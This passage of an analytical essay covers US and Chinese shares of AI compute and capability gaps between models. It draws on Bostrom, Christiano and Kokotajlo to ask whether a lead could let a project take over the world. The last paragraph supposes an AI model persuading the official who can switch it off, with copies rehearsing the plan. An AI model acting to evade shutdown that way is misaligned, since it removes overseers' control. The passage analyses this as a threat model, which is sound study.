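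Counting chips without weighting them by computing power would overstate China's share of that power. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that repeats Epoch AI's data, reports that China received 18 percent of the world's AI chips but less than 10 percent of their computing power. It also reports that the American share of new computing power was 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

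These shares count compute in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this unit compares a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with an H100's. The shares therefore don't account for memory, links between chips or utilisation.

Ownership doesn't always show who can use the chips either. Google owns far more compute than OpenAI uses, but it rents much of that compute to customers and uses some of the rest for search and advertising. Epoch AI is not sure whether Google's AI laboratory had more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its competitor Anthropic a whole data centre, with compute equivalent to about 300,000 H100s.

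### Models built with less

Chinese developers have made strong models despite having far fewer chips. DeepSeek's V3, which was cheap to train, is the best-known example. In April 2025, a commentary that RAND republished as *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that America's much larger total compute would matter more.

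Every leading model on Epoch AI's capability index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Still, seven months is not long for a country with so much less compute.

A lead in training compute is worth only a modest amount of time because effective compute grows so fast. If one developer has *R* times as much training compute as another, and effective compute grows *G*-fold each year for both, the second developer reaches the first one's present level after

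months of delay = 12 × ln R / ln G

A 16-fold compute advantage equals 14 months of growth at 10.7 times a year, the rate Alexander used to correct Cotra's forecast. Doubling the advantage to 32-fold would add only three and a half months. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a similar estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a 16-fold American advantage should give a 13-month lead, but that Chinese developers recover about half of this by training on the outputs of American models. The remaining six and a half months are close to the gap that Epoch AI measured, but the estimate uses Epoch AI's index, so it does not independently confirm that gap.

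The number of copies of a model that a country can run grows in proportion to its compute, so a country with 16 times as much compute can run 16 times as many copies. Distillation does not remove this advantage because, as ChinaTalk notes, a country that has copied or stolen a model still needs compute to use it on a large scale.

John Villasenor wrote for the Brookings Institution in 2025 that a shortage of chips could help China because "scarcity fosters innovation". He argued that Chinese companies had to find efficient ways to train models and would eventually have plenty of chips as well. IAPS replies that if having less compute were an advantage, governments would tax chip imports and companies would sell their chips, but both are buying as many as they can. When methods improve, developers train larger models and serve more users instead of buying fewer chips.

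This reply shows that more compute is better, but not that it alone decides who is ahead. A country with a seventh of its rival's chips could do as much work if its methods were seven times as efficient. But it would fall behind as soon as the rival copied those methods, which are easier to copy than chip factories.

### How long a lead is decisive?

Bostrom compares the leader's head start with the length of takeoff, the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts a month, a project with a six-month head start finishes takeoff five months before the next project begins it. If takeoff lasts five years, the two projects go through most of it at the same time.

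He also considers a "crossover", after which a project's own AI contributes more to its progress than the rest of the world does. According to a 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, he expected progress to accelerate after this point, which might give the leader a decisive advantage even in a slower takeoff. KatjaGrace pointed out in the reading group that before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from outside, so everybody else must be improving about as fast. After the crossover, the leader's progress depends much more on how much AI labour it can run.

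Christiano, who took part in the same discussion, saw little reason to expect a decisive advantage without a rapid and surprising change. If a company dominated the economy, he thought, governments would be more likely to seize its assets than it would be to seize theirs. But he could imagine different resources suddenly becoming important, so that a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might have 90 percent after the change. Something like this could happen to the owners of AI chips if AI labour quickly became most of the world's labour.

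Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even a gradual takeoff had at least a 30 percent chance of giving one project the power to take over the world. He compared countries using chess ratings, in which a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90 percent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had a 400-point advantage over the entire world of 1910. So a 30-year lead would have been decisive in the industrial era, and if AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of three years to about four months should be enough. The leading project would not have to discover more than the rest of the world combined, because it could keep its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones.

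He later explained in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had mistakenly treated a lead in secret ideas as a lead in time. Suppose everyone discovers 30 ideas a year and the leader has 90 secret ones, which puts it three years ahead. If progress becomes ten times as fast, rivals discover 300 ideas a year and can make up the 90 in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader now needs 900 secret ideas.

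If the leader and its rivals each relied only on their own discoveries, the lead would stay at three years. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second stays three seconds behind. But if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its rivals speed up almost as much as it does, and most of the three-year lead disappears.

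The review made Kokotajlo less confident, but he still thought one company could gain a decisive advantage if it was doing about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Shares of compute might give some warning of this. If OpenAI had 12.5 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025 and kept quadrupling it each year while the world total tripled, it would pass 30 percent around the end of 2028. But OpenAI uses much of its compute to serve customers, so its share of research could be quite different.

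A country can pass such a level much sooner than a company can. Christiano thought a major power could plausibly pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not need to fight its government if its technology could help it gain control of that government through lobbying and activism.

### Four months behind

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models. In July AISI found that they were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. These gaps are at the low end of Kokotajlo's range. By his reasoning, a lead this short would be decisive only if progress were about 100 times as fast as in the industrial era, and 10 times as fast would not be enough.

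The same gap would matter more if research accelerated. If AI made progress ten times as fast, a country seven months behind would be behind by nearly six years of progress at the old rate. The gap might also shrink, since rivals could still copy published methods and distil released models. If a company kept its best model for its own research, rivals would find both harder, and outsiders would find it harder to measure the gap.

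Anthropic argues that if the United States and its allies restrict both distillation and China's access to compute, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit commercially from these restrictions. A lead could also sustain itself if the leader deploys its AI widely and reinvests the gains. RAND calls an early lead that becomes lasting in this way a "decisive economic advantage."

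Open-weight models limit how long anybody can keep an ability to themselves. If a model that can break into company networks appears in January and an open-weight model can do the same in June, only the first developer has the ability for about five months. After that, the main difference between that developer and those using the open-weight model may be how many copies each can run.

### What more copies can make up for

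Running more copies of a model can make up for some lack of ability when people can divide the work into separate attempts. In the earlier example of a 32-step attack, an attempt succeeds only if the model gets every step right. The next table shows how many independent attempts a weaker model needs to be as likely to succeed at least once as a model that gets 99 percent of steps right is to succeed in one attempt.

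| Success at each step | Attempts finished | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 72% | 1 |
| 95% | 19% | 6 |
| 90% | 3% | 37 |
| 80% | 0.08% | About 1,600 |
| 50% | 0.00000002% | About 5.5 billion |

A sevenfold advantage in compute makes up for the difference between 99 and 95 percent. A data centre with 300,000 copies could easily make up for the difference between 99 and 80 percent, but at 50 percent each copy would have to try more than 18,000 times. The amount of compute matters most when rivals have models of similar ability, and a large enough difference in ability can make it almost irrelevant.

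Real copies are less useful than the table suggests, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Even a million more attempts might not have helped GPT-5 with the METR tasks it always failed. The table also assumes that failed attempts do no harm. This is true for an attacker searching its own copy of a program for flaws, but not for an attacker whose failures set off an alarm.

Defenders can also divide their work, and they often have more of it. A government that wants to protect 50,000 networks has to check all of them, while an attacker may need to get into only one. If both sides' models are equally good at finding flaws, the government could need many times the attacker's compute to find and fix them first.

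The amount of compute matters least when the outcome depends on a single act, such as persuading the one official who can switch a system off. Running another 6 million copies elsewhere doesn't improve a model's 50 percent chance of success. Some of those copies could help it prepare, by playing the part of the official or looking for weaknesses in the plan. But a few hundred might be enough for that, and a rival with a small fraction of the world's chips could run that many.
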